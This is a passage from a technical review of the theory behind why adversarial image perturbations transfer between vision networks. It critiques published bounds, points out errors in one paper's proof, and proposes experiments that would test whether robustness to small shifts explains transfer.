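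With these constants, however, the bound is never above zero, so the theorem is true but guarantees nothing, since a probability is always at least zero. Smoothness implies that δ moves at most c_f along the surrogate's gradient on every image, and at least c_h along the target's. Because the gradient directions can differ only so much, these two movements differ by at most r√(2 − 2s_min), so c_h − c_f is never larger than the term subtracted from it. The bound also stays at or below zero if the attack sometimes fails on the surrogate or the networks make mistakes on clean images.

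The upper bound is more informative. It also assumes that no gradient is longer than B:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_f + \xi_h}{\ell_{\min} - rB\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1 + s_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta r^2}$$

Here ξ_f and ξ_h are the networks' average losses on clean images, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either network has for label t on any clean image. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive.

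The square root comes from geometry. The single δ that best aligns with two gradients points halfway between them. Its cosine with each gradient is 1 if the gradients are identical and about 0.71 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose both clean losses are 0.05, ℓ_min is 5, rB is 2.4 and βr² is 0.1. The bound is 100% if the gradients are identical, which makes it useless. It falls to 12% if they are perpendicular and to 4% if they are opposite.

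But the bound covers only fairly weak attacks. A perturbation of length r can't change a loss by more than rB, so in this example the loss for label t stays at 2.6 or higher, and neither network can give t a probability above about 7%. For an attack to make the surrogate confident in the wrong label, rB must be close to ℓ_min or larger, and then the condition on the denominator usually fails.

*TRS* also trains groups of networks to have dissimilar gradients and smooth losses. Under a multi-step attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, a group trained only for dissimilar gradients classified 0% of images correctly. Penalising large gradients at the training images raised this to 15.7%, and penalising them throughout a neighbourhood of each image raised it to 50.5%. These results support the claim that dissimilar gradients aren't enough, but they are weaker evidence about transfer because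 smoothing also makes each network harder to fool directly.

### What flatness adds

These bounds describe the networks as a whole, not individual perturbations. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, instead ask what happens to the loss when a particular adversarial image moves from one network to another. They define the gap

$$D(x+\delta) = J_h(x+\delta, y) - J_f(x+\delta, y)$$

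and bound its average square over natural images:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[D(x+\delta)^2\right] \le\; & \mathbb{E}\left[D(x)^2 + C\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2\right] \\
& + (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \lVert\nabla J_f(x+\delta)\rVert^2\right] \\
& + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial^2 J_f(x+\delta)}{\partial x_i^2}\right|\right]
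\end{aligned}$$

The first line measures how much the two networks differ on clean images. The second measures the slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial image, and the third measures the curvature of that loss. The constant C depends on how quickly the probability changes from one image to the next.

The theorem assumes that this probability and its rate of change are bounded, and that adversarial images are no more common in nature than clean ones. It also assumes that the surrogate's loss at x + δ is at least as high as the target's, that the surrogate resembles a ResNet, and that δ is small. At a budget of 16/255, ‖δ‖² can reach about 593, but Fan and colleagues argue that the theory still applies because iterative attacks take small steps.

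Fan and colleagues equate flatness with a small slope and argue that flatness alone doesn't guarantee transfer, because the bound also depends on curvature. Their example is sin(x²). At its first peak, near x = 1.25, the slope is zero but the second derivative is about −6.3, so the function falls quickly on either side.

This is more consistent with research on flatness than it seems. The measures used by Liu and Wang and by Zhang and colleagues cover a whole neighbourhood, so a sharply curved peak would not count as flat. Fan and colleagues' attack also searches for a flat neighbourhood, by penalising slopes at random points around the adversarial image.

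The proof doesn't establish that curvature matters, either. An upper bound can contain a term that has no effect on the quantity it bounds. In this case, the curvature term comes from the inner product in

$$\lVert \nabla J_h - \nabla J_f \rVert^2 = \lVert \nabla J_h \rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla J_f \rVert^2 - 2\, \nabla J_h \cdot \nabla J_f$$

Fan and colleagues assume that this inner product is never negative at x + δ, since perturbations often have some effect on the target. The last term then cannot raise the total, so they could have dropped it. Instead, they bounded it with second derivatives, which introduced the curvature term.

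Other steps in the proof need fixing before anyone can rely on the bound. C should be the largest ratio between the probability of a clean image and that of its adversarial version. If adversarial images are less probable, this ratio is at least 1 and could be enormous, but the paper's formula makes C at most 1. The proof also writes D(x + δ) as D(x) plus a change, but omits the cross term when squaring the sum.

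Fan and colleagues then derive a lower limit on the target's loss, claiming that J_h² is at least |J_f² − K|, where K is the right-hand side of the bound on the gap. This doesn't follow from that bound. If J_f is 10, J_h is 5 and K is 25, the squared gap is within the bound, but J_h² is only 25, while the claim requires at least 75. The bound supports only the weaker statement that the target's root-mean-square loss is at least the surrogate's minus √K.

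Zhang and colleagues, in their work on deceptive flatness, draw a more favourable conclusion about flatness. With Ψ for their combined measure of flatness, Zhang and colleagues' bound amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[J_h(x', y)\right] \;\ge\; J_f(x+\delta, y) - \Psi(x+\delta) - \sup \left|J_h - J_f\right|$$

The average on the left and the largest gap on the right are both over a neighbourhood of the adversarial image. The inequality holds because moving from x + δ to a nearby image lowers the surrogate's loss by at most Ψ, and switching from the surrogate to the target lowers the loss by at most the largest gap.

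Zhang and colleagues conclude that flatness improves transfer, but flatness appears in the bound only because the left side averages over nearby images. The attacker submits x + δ itself, where the target's loss is at least the surrogate's loss minus the gap, however sharp the peak is.

Flatness around x + δ would matter if the target's loss surface were roughly a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, so that J_h(x) ≈ J_f(x + u) for some short vector u. The target's loss at x + δ would then be close to the surrogate's loss at x + δ + u, which stays high if the surrogate's loss is flat around x + δ. Networks may plausibly differ in this way, but this is an extra assumption.

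*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* also derives a bound on transfer that includes flatness and a measure of how much the models differ on adversarial images. But *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* lists the lack of a theoretical basis for the link between flatness and transfer among its limitations.

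### Transfer as generalisation

The results so far compare one surrogate with one target. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) makes the overfitting account's analogy with training precise by treating surrogates and targets alike as random draws from a distribution P of networks. For N surrogates f₁ to f_N, the attacker can measure the average loss L_E but wants a high expected loss L_P:

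$$L_E(\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{f_i}(x+\delta, y), \qquad L_P(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\left[J_h(x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The transfer error of δ is L_P(δ*) − L_P(δ), where δ* is the perturbation within the budget that has the highest L_P.

A standard argument from learning theory shows why the two averages need to be close. If δ maximises L_E, then L_E(δ*) is no higher than L_E(δ), and

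$$L_P(\delta^*) - L_P(\delta) \;\le\; \left[L_P(\delta^*) - L_E(\delta^*)\right] + \left[L_E(\delta) - L_P(\delta)\right] \;\le\; 2\sup_{\delta'} \left|L_P(\delta') - L_E(\delta')\right|$$

The limit has to hold for every allowed perturbation because the attacker chooses δ after seeing the surrogates. If δ were chosen in advance, its success rate on 100 independently drawn networks would estimate its success rate on new ones to within a few percentage points. But an attacker who searches through a huge number of perturbations may find one that just happens to work well on those 100.

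The paper's upper bound on transfer error therefore includes a version of Rademacher complexity, which measures the attacker's freedom to fit the surrogates. It is roughly how well an attacker could fool a randomly chosen half of the surrogates while leaving the other half unaffected. If an attacker can do this easily whichever half is chosen, fooling the surrogates is little evidence that the attack will fool other networks.

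With one surrogate, the attacker can always choose between a perturbation that fools the network and one that doesn't, so complexity is as high as it can be and the standard bound gives no useful guarantee. Most of Liu and Wang's experiments, including their measurements of local invariance, use only one surrogate.

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* also breaks transfer error into parts that depend on vulnerability and diversity. Under this decomposition, surrogates are better when the attack is strong on them and their predictions vary. These two properties conflict, because an attack that makes every surrogate confidently wrong leaves less room for their predictions to differ.

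The perturbation δ can have a low transfer error and still fail on most target networks. This happens when δ matches the best perturbation but no perturbation fools many networks. A full explanation would therefore also need an existence result like Fawzi and colleagues', but for many networks at once.

The theory also assumes that the target models come from the same distribution as the surrogates. Liu and Wang's attack on four convolutional surrogates often fooled vision transformers too, but the theory doesn't guarantee this because transformers belong to a different family of models. Theories of learning have the same limitation when the test data differ from the training data.

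None of these bounds contains a term for image transformations. The ensemble framework comes closest, because an attacker can treat transformed copies of the surrogate as extra networks. But 20 such copies share the same weights, so they aren't independent draws from P, and a bound that treated them as independent would be too optimistic.

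## What a theory of the link would have to show

None of these bounds explains why surviving small shifts should help a perturbation fool other networks. Liu and Wang explain it in one sentence, without a derivation, writing that a perturbation δ that does well on average over shifts "generalizes more effectively to the transfer gap between surrogate and target models". They give this as their reason for training δ to do well on average instead of on the worst shift.

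The sentence conflates two kinds of generalisation. LI-Boost samples 30 shifts per step, and a δ that works on those will probably work on other shifts drawn in the same way. This is ordinary statistical generalisation, and it involves only the surrogate. Concluding that δ will also work on other networks requires the further premise that switching networks affects δ in roughly the way a small shift does.

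### A condition that would be enough

The premise is easiest to state if the loss is nearly linear, so that δ raises it by the inner product of δ and the gradient. The derivation that follows is an illustration and not a published theorem. Suppose the target's gradient is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the surrogate's gradient, plus a remainder r that is unrelated to δ:

$$\nabla J_h(x, y) = \sum_s w_s\, S_s^{-1}\, \nabla J_f(x, y) + r, \qquad r \cdot \delta \approx 0$$

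Here S_s is a shift by s, and the weights w_s are non-negative and add up to 1. Moving the gradient one way has the same effect on the inner product as moving δ the other way, so

$$\begin{aligned}
J_h(x+\delta, y) - J_h(x, y) &\approx \sum_s w_s\, \nabla J_f(x, y) \cdot S_s\delta \\
&\approx \sum_s w_s \left[J_f(x + S_s\delta, y) - J_f(x, y)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The amount by which δ raises the target's loss is then the weighted average of the amounts by which its shifted copies raise the surrogate's loss. Suppose the unshifted position has a weight of 20% and small shifts share the other 80%. A perturbation that raises the surrogate's loss by 10 in its original position and by nothing elsewhere raises the target's loss by only 2, while one that raises the surrogate's loss by 6 in every position raises the target's by 6. Robustness would cause transfer, and LI-Boost would maximise this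 weighted average as long as it sampled shifts in proportion to w_s.

One network's gradient could be a sum of shifted copies of another's if the two networks respond to the same features at slightly different positions. The target might be most sensitive to a dog's ear one pixel further left than the surrogate is, and to its nose two pixels further down. The gradients would then match region by region, each after its own small shift. The total gain adds up over regions, so with many regions it would be close to an average over shifts. This is a conjecture, but researchers could check it by finding the shift at which the two gradients match best in each region.

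The remainder of the target's gradient can be much larger than the part the networks share. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine of 0.024 between the gradients of surrogates and unseen models under MI-FGSM, and 0.032 under an attack designed to find weaknesses common to all the surrogates. A cosine of 0.024 is about nine times the typical size for random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions, but it leaves almost all of the target's gradient unexplained. If the remainder is unrelated to δ, its effects mostly cancel over so many values. That assumption is demanding, though, because a remainder with a cosine of only −0.02 with δ could cancel most of the gain.

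The linear version also can't explain any advantage LI-Boost has over a blur with the same shift weights, since the two are equivalent when the gradient doesn't change with δ. If experiments show such an advantage, the theory will have to cover perturbations large enough to change the gradient.

Counting errors instead of losses avoids the linear assumption. Suppose each target corresponds to some shift s, and errs on x + δ exactly when the surrogate errs on x + S_sδ. Allow a share π of the targets to be exceptions. Let T be the share of targets that δ fools, and let I_w be the local invariance of δ with each shift weighted by the share of targets that correspond to it. Then

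$$\left|T - I_w\right| \le \pi$$

because only the exceptions can make the two shares differ.

With equal weights, I_w is the local invariance that Liu and Wang measured. For MI-FGSM, local invariance is close to the average transfer rate, both with and without LI-Boost. But BPA's transfer rate without LI-Boost is 31 points higher than its local invariance, so at least 31% of cases would have to be exceptions. Giving small shifts more weight might close this gap, since perturbations probably survive those more often. However, the weights describe how networks differ, so the same weights would have to fit every attack. Checking this would require the survival rate at each shift, but Liu and Wang report only the average.

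### A four-pixel example in which the premise fails

Nothing that an attacker can measure on the surrogate shows whether the premise holds. Take an image of four pixels in a ring, so that a value shifted off one end reappears at the other, and consider a coarse pattern L and a fine pattern H:

$$L = (1, 1, -1, -1), \qquad H = (1, -1, 1, -1)$$

Let the surrogate's gradient be L + 2H = (3, −1, 1, −3). With a linear loss, the gain from a pattern is its inner product with the gradient. The table gives the gains on the surrogate, with and without a shift, and on two possible targets, one with gradient L and one with gradient H.

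| Pattern | Surrogate, no shift | Surrogate, one pixel right | Surrogate, one pixel left | Target with gradient L | Target with gradient H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| H | 8 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 4 |

H raises the surrogate's loss twice as much as L does, but after a one-pixel shift H lowers the loss by as much as it had raised it, while L has no effect. Averaged over the three positions, L raises the loss by 1.3 and H lowers it by 2.7, so L is the more robust pattern. L also transfers better to the target with gradient L, but it has no effect on the target with gradient H, where H works. An attacker who has only the surrogate can't tell which of these gradients the target has.

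The target with gradient L satisfies the sufficient condition exactly. Weighting the unshifted copy of the surrogate's gradient by ½ and each of the two one-pixel shifts by ¼ gives L/2, which points in the same direction as L. No non-negative weights on these three copies give H. Adding a two-pixel shift makes H possible, because that shift reverses L and leaves H unchanged, so averaging it with the unshifted copy gives H. The premise therefore has to specify which shifts count. If it allows large ones, it can be true of targets on which robustness to small shifts is a disadvantage.

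The example also rules out any proof that uses only the surrogate, because such a proof would apply equally to both targets and couldn't conclude that L transfers better. Existing bounds do depend on the target, through gradient alignment or, in the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, through how often two classifiers disagree. But neither quantity measures whether two models respond to the same pattern in different places.

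If a share p of all targets has gradient L and the rest have gradient H, the average gain is 4p for pattern L and 4(1 − p) for pattern H. L, the robust pattern, transfers better only if p is more than one half. Whether robustness helps would then depend on which networks people train, and we could find out only by measuring those networks.

### Do networks differ the way small shifts do?

One reason to think so is that networks sample images on different grids. Many layers of a convolutional network keep only some of their responses, such as every second one (a stride of two). *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives the example of a unit that fires only when a feature is exactly at its centre. With a stride of two, the layer detects the feature on even pixels and misses it on odd ones. Strides multiply through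 the network, reaching a factor of 60 in InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance is guaranteed for only one shift in 3,600. Azulay and Weiss cite *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) as showing that invariance holds for shifts by multiples of this factor.

Vision transformers also have a grid, since they cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide. They usually add a code for each patch's position. Shifting the image by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch but not the position codes. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, 2023) identifies both the division into patches and the position codes as sources of inconsistent predictions, along with forms of attention that use only some of the patches.

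Different grids don't by themselves establish the premise, however. A target that shifts its input and then runs the surrogate moves both the image and δ, whereas the premise requires δ to move while the image stays still. If the surrogate were perfectly shift-invariant, this target would behave identically to it, and it wouldn't matter whether δ remained adversarial when moved on its own. Different grids can therefore support the premise only if networks are not shift-invariant and part of the gradient stays in place when the image moves.

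Liu and Wang say networks are known for strong translation invariance, which is only roughly true. Azulay and Weiss shifted randomly cropped photos diagonally by one pixel and found that the top label changed for 5% to 14% of them, depending on the network. When they put small copies of the photos on a black background, the label changed for 11% to 29%. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software packages changed their labels on 6% and 14% of the cropped photos, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how sensitive a network is.

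More recent networks do somewhat better. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop within a larger photo, which imitates a slight turn of the camera. The table shows the percentage of labels that stayed the same under a random shift and under the worst shift an adversary could choose. ConvNeXt-L is a modern convolutional network, open-CLIP and DINOv2 are large models trained on huge image collections, and AFC is a convolutional network designed to be invariant to shifts in which pixels wrap around the edges.

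| Network | Random, 1 pixel | Random, 9 pixels | Worst, 1 pixel | Worst, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 91.6 | 86.5 | 69.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 85.7 |
| open-CLIP | 94.4 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 93.5 | 84.2 |
| AFC | 99.1 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 87.7 |

A label can stay the same while the features behind it change. Shifman and Weiss also used each network's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. With ResNet-50, a random one-pixel shift changed the retrieved picture 24% of the time but the label only 5.5% of the time. Gradients depend on these features, so they may be less stable than the labels.

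Invariance on clean photos may also be weak evidence about perturbations. Azulay and Weiss argue that training on randomly cropped photos teaches networks invariance only for images similar to the training photos. An adversarial image is unusual by design. This could explain the contrast Liu and Wang started from, between shifted photos and shifted perturbations, but it would not by itself imply anything about transfer.

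### Comparing gradients directly

Researchers could test the premise by shifting the surrogate's gradient and comparing it with the target's. Let c(s) be the cosine between the target's gradient and the surrogate's gradient after a shift by s. A positive c(s) isn't enough, because a smooth gradient resembles its own shifted copies and would match the target after a shift even if the networks responded in exactly the same places. The right baseline is a(s), the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and its own copy shifted by s. Ignoring edge effects, and if the remainder is also unrelated to the shifted gradients, the premise implies

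$$c(s) \;\propto\; \sum_t w_t\, a(s - t)$$

so c should be a blurred version of a and fall off more slowly with distance. If the networks share part of their gradient without any displacement, c and a should have the same shape. The comparison would also give an estimate of the weights w_s.

The bounds in *TRS* use the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the models' gradients over all possible images and labels, which nobody can measure on real networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses a practical alternative, the average cosine over a set of images. But it points out that a cosine over the full gradient treats every pixel as active, even when a defended network suppresses many of the less sensitive regions. For such networks, it would make sense to repeat the comparison using only the regions that affect the output.

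The closest existing measurement is in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, which averages the surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of the image. Across 5,000 images and two pairs of networks, the averaged gradient was more similar to the target's gradient than the ordinary gradient was, and the similarity kept rising with the number of copies. The paper also splits ResNet-34's gradient on one photo into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small step along either one changed ResNet-34's prediction. A small step in the averaged direction also changed DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

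This is good evidence that other networks share only part of a surrogate's gradient, and that averaging helps to separate that part from the rest. It isn't evidence of displacement between networks, since averaging over noise can remove fluctuations peculiar to the surrogate even if both networks respond in the same places.

### From a premise to a usable bound

The inequality |T − I_w| ≤ π includes local invariance, but it is true by definition if researchers measure π on the same perturbations whose transfer they want to explain. To make it a prediction, they would have to estimate the weights and π on some attacks and then predict the transfer of others. BPA would be a good test. If the transfer predicted for BPA using weights estimated from MI-FGSM and BSR were off by much more than π, the theory would be wrong or incomplete.

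The premise would fail if c(s) fell as quickly as a(s) for most pairs of networks. Shifts might still improve transfer, but for another reason, such as smoothing.

### Why a few pixels work best

Liu and Wang found that LI-Boost transfers best when its shifts go up to six pixels, and a full account must explain why. Under the sufficient condition, the best range matches the displacement between networks, so the estimated weights should extend over a few pixels. If the weights were concentrated within one pixel, or spread over twenty, while the best range stayed at six, displacement could not be the explanation.

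Liu and Wang suggest that a larger range of shifts makes it harder to find a good perturbation. If so, giving the attack more steps and more sampled shifts should make the best range larger. But if the best range instead has to match a displacement between networks, extra computation should change it little.

Image size offers another test. Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, while most of the other networks in Liu and Wang's tests take 224. If networks differ in where they respond to parts of an object, the displacement should grow in proportion to image size, so the best range for networks that take the larger images should be about eight pixels. If pixel grids set the displacement, it should depend on strides and patch sizes instead. A theory of the link should predict one of these results, rather than only fit the six-pixel range already observed.

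### From convolutional networks to transformers

A theory should also predict how well robustness on a convolutional surrogate carries over to a transformer, which, unlike the surrogate, divides the image into a grid of patches. Experiments with visible adversarial patches suggest that this grid can matter a lot. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) describes attacks that replace one 16-pixel square of the image and then move it. On DeiT-tiny, a small vision transformer, the moved square fooled the network on 2.5% of images after a one-pixel shift but on 29.2% after a 16-pixel shift, which lined it up with the next patch. On ResNet-18, both figures were below 1%.

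A perturbation may fool a transformer more reliably after a shift of 16 pixels than after a shift of one. These squares can take any pixel values, unlike a faint δ spread over the whole image, so the effect may be weaker for the perturbations that Liu and Wang studied. The squares hardly transferred to other models, even when they lined up with the grid. It therefore seems that a perturbation can withstand shifts that match one network's grid and still not transfer.

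The grid's influence also depends on training. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) reports that squares aligned with the grid raised the loss of an ordinary DeiT-S much more than squares centred where four patches meet. An adversarially trained DeiT-S did not show this pattern. A theory that used only the architecture to predict the effect of displacement would miss this difference.

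LI-Boost helps about as much against transformers as against convolutional networks. It should help much less against transformers if patch grids were a major obstacle, so the results count against any theory that predicts a large gap between the two families. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LI-Boost adds an average of 14.5 points to MI-FGSM's success rate on the four other convolutional networks and 12.4 points on the four transformers. The transformers start from lower rates, and in log-odds their gain is slightly larger (0.67 against 0.61). With ViT as the surrogate, LI-Boost adds 8.0 points to FPR's success rate on five convolutional networks and 10.0 on three other transformers.

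Transformers with the grid effects removed would allow a cleaner experiment. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) modifies XCiT, a transformer that already uses some convolutions, so that shifts barely affect it. In the larger of the two modified versions, the share of images that kept their label after a random shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy stayed at about 82%. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) makes similar changes to four transformers, including Swin, one of Liu and Wang's targets.

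If mismatched grids explain the link between robustness and transfer, LI-Boost should help less when the surrogate and target are both shift-invariant than when both are the original versions. An equally large gain would refute that explanation, but the networks might still respond to different parts of an object, because even two perfectly shift-invariant networks can differ in that way.

### Which transformations matter

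Nothing in the derivation is special to shifts. For any linear transformation A of δ, such as a small rotation or stretch, moving A from δ to the gradient works in the same way:

$$\nabla J_f \cdot A\delta = A^{\top}\nabla J_f \cdot \delta$$

The target model's gradient could be a weighted sum of rotated or stretched copies of the surrogate model's gradient. A full theory would estimate a weight for each kind of transformation and predict that transfer correlates only with robustness to the transformations with large weights.

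*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* suggested in 2018 that robustness to general transformations might improve transfer. It drew an analogy with learning theory, where stable methods tend to do better on new data, but did not explain why one transformation should matter more than another.

A useful comparison would be to mirror the perturbation δ while leaving the image unchanged, since nobody expects mirroring to resemble the difference between two networks. If robustness to mirroring predicted transfer as well as robustness to small shifts did, the premise that networks differ in ways that resemble small shifts would not explain the correlation.

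### Holding margin, frequency and flatness fixed

The theory also has to predict that more robust perturbations transfer better even among those with the same margin, frequency content and flatness. Otherwise one of those properties might account for the whole benefit. Robustness can vary even when frequency content is fixed, although smooth patterns survive shifts better. Two perturbations can have the same mix of frequencies, yet one raises the surrogate's loss mainly through its coarse part and the other mainly through its fine part. With a nearly linear loss, the first would survive small shifts better.

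The sufficient condition predicts that the first of these perturbations also transfers better, as long as the target's gradient is an average of shifted copies of the surrogate's. If the two perturbations in such pairs transferred equally well to targets that meet the condition, the theory would be wrong. If the difference disappeared only after matching on flatness, the theory would have to explain why the target's loss is also flat, or at least high, where the surrogate's loss is flat.
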